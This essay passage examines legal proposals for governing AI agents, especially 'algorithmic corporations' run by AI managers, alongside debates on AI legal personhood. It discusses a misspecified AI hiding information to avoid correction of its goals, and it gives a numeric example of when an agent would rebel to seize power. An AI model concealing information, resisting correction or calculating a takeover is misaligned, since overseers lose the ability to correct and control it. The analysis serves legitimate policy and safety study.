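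Incomplete contracts mostly work because law and custom fill the gaps. The pea farmer knows roughly what a judge would say about the hurricane, so the parties seldom need to ask one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can likewise use a society's rules and habits to work out what an instruction leaves unsaid.

Today's language models are probably fairly good at identifying unwritten terms, because they were trained on many judgments and complaints. But a model can identify an unwritten term and still break it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The farmer has a further reason to deliver good peas, because a judge can make him pay for bad ones.

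Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI agent seems at first not to need such a reason, because its designer gives it its goal, whereas an employee arrives with goals of her own. But if the reward function differs even slightly from what the designer meant, the system and the designer have different goals, and each may pursue its own. A system that expects its designer to correct the reward function might hide information to prevent the correction. A mistake in writing the reward function can therefore lead the system to adopt a convergent sub-goal, that of keeping its present goals.

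One solution economists offer to conflicts of this kind among people is to sell the project to the agent. A manager who buys a farm for a fixed price and keeps whatever it earns has every reason to run it well. This works only if she can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk. An AI agent has no money to buy the project unless the law lets it hold some.

### Companies run by AI

In March 2026, Arbel and colleagues proposed something close to that, an "algorithmic corporation" (A-corp) with AI managers, human owners and the legal powers of an ordinary corporation. Unlike many ordinary companies, it would have to disclose its owners.

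The managers would control the A-corp with a secret digital key. An AI agent with this key could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect a household's network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to \$100. The law would treat any action under these permissions as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require AI agents that do significant business to belong to an A-corp, and businesses that deal with them to check that they do.

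The proposal uses instrumental convergence as a means of control, though writers on AI usually treat agents' need for money and computing power as the danger. Arbel and colleagues argue that if agents must keep these resources in an A-corp, a court can discourage harm by threatening to take them away. The agents needn't fear the loss or care about the law, as long as they recognise that they need the resources to do their work. An agent that manages a warehouse, for example, can't buy stock without money.

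Agents with the main key would also have a reason to share it only with agents that had the same goals, since others might spend the money differently. If one copy of a model has to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen, the first might let the second look up taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. An A-corp that gave its keys to the wrong agents would waste its money and close. So Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent with stable goals, which the law could then reward and punish. They don't claim that the threat of losing assets would always be enough. The A-corp's owners could lose their investment, and a court could make them pay more if they had underfunded it for the risks it took or told it to break the law.

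One objection is that this attributes wants and fears to software. Arbel and colleagues answer that they mean only that AI agents behave in ways that tend to bring about certain results. That is enough for fines to work on an agent that plans, but an agent that acts out of habit might never consider the fine.

A harder problem is that fines may not deter the agents that most need deterring, which are those with goals their owners don't share. A fine that empties the warehouse deters an agent whose only goal is to keep it full. But an owner has no reason to let an agent spend the company's money on goals he doesn't share. He can take the profit as dividends, which leaves the agent with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay successful agents a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they like. That would restore the threat, but only by giving money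 to agents with goals that nobody chose. Grace had counted the opposite arrangement, in which AI systems' earnings go to their human owners, as a safeguard.

Some writers on AI safety worry about a treacherous turn, in which an AI agent behaves well only until it is strong enough to rebel. An A-corp might give an agent that strength. Arbel and colleagues reply that a prosperous agent has more to lose by rebelling, and that other A-corps would help to defend a legal order from which they profit. But wealth can also make a rebellion more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 5% of what it wants by behaving, and has a 4% chance of seizing everything if it rebels. It has reason to behave. If its A-corp's success raises what it can expect from behaving to 40% and its chance of seizing everything to 20%, it has even more reason to behave. If that chance instead rises to 50%, it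 has reason to rebel. Whether A-corps would make rebellion less likely therefore depends on how much power their money could buy and on whether other A-corps would resist.

Arbel and colleagues also consider whether successful A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They think that without A-corps, the profits of automation may go to a few AI companies, whereas governments can tax A-corps and share out the money. People would still have the vote and could limit the size of A-corps or keep them out of important industries. This is a fair answer to someone who worries mainly about inequality, but it won't satisfy Kulveit and colleagues, who expect votes to count for less once governments no longer need voters.

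Other lawyers would rather keep AI systems from running companies at all. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime, and expected them to register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues hope to prevent this by denying unregistered agents access to American markets and computing power, but doing so thoroughly would require international cooperation.

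In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. In his view, the comparison with corporations fails because a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, while even the people who made an AI system may not understand what it does. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. A machine also does not need to be a legal person to do business, since the law already treats contracts made by software as the acts of whoever uses it.

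These objections are strong against making the car a legal person and doing nothing more, but weaker against an A-corp, which would own property and have known human owners. Chesterman prefers clearer duties of oversight and compulsory financial security against harm, though he accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent. The remaining dispute is whether the law should ever penalize the AI agent itself. Arbel and colleagues think it must, because even a careful owner may be unable to predict what an agent will do. If a Walmart employee commits a murder that no manager could have foreseen, they say, it makes little sense to punish only Walmart.

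But the state can imprison the employee, whereas it can take only money, permissions and computing power from an A-corp. Delaware requires an ordinary corporation's directors to be human, so there is always somebody in Parnell's position. An A-corp's owners might lose their investment, but there would be nobody at the top who might go to prison for their own decisions. The law could require every A-corp to appoint a human director with personal liability. That director would have a strong reason to be careful, but could prevent only the harm they noticed and understood in time.
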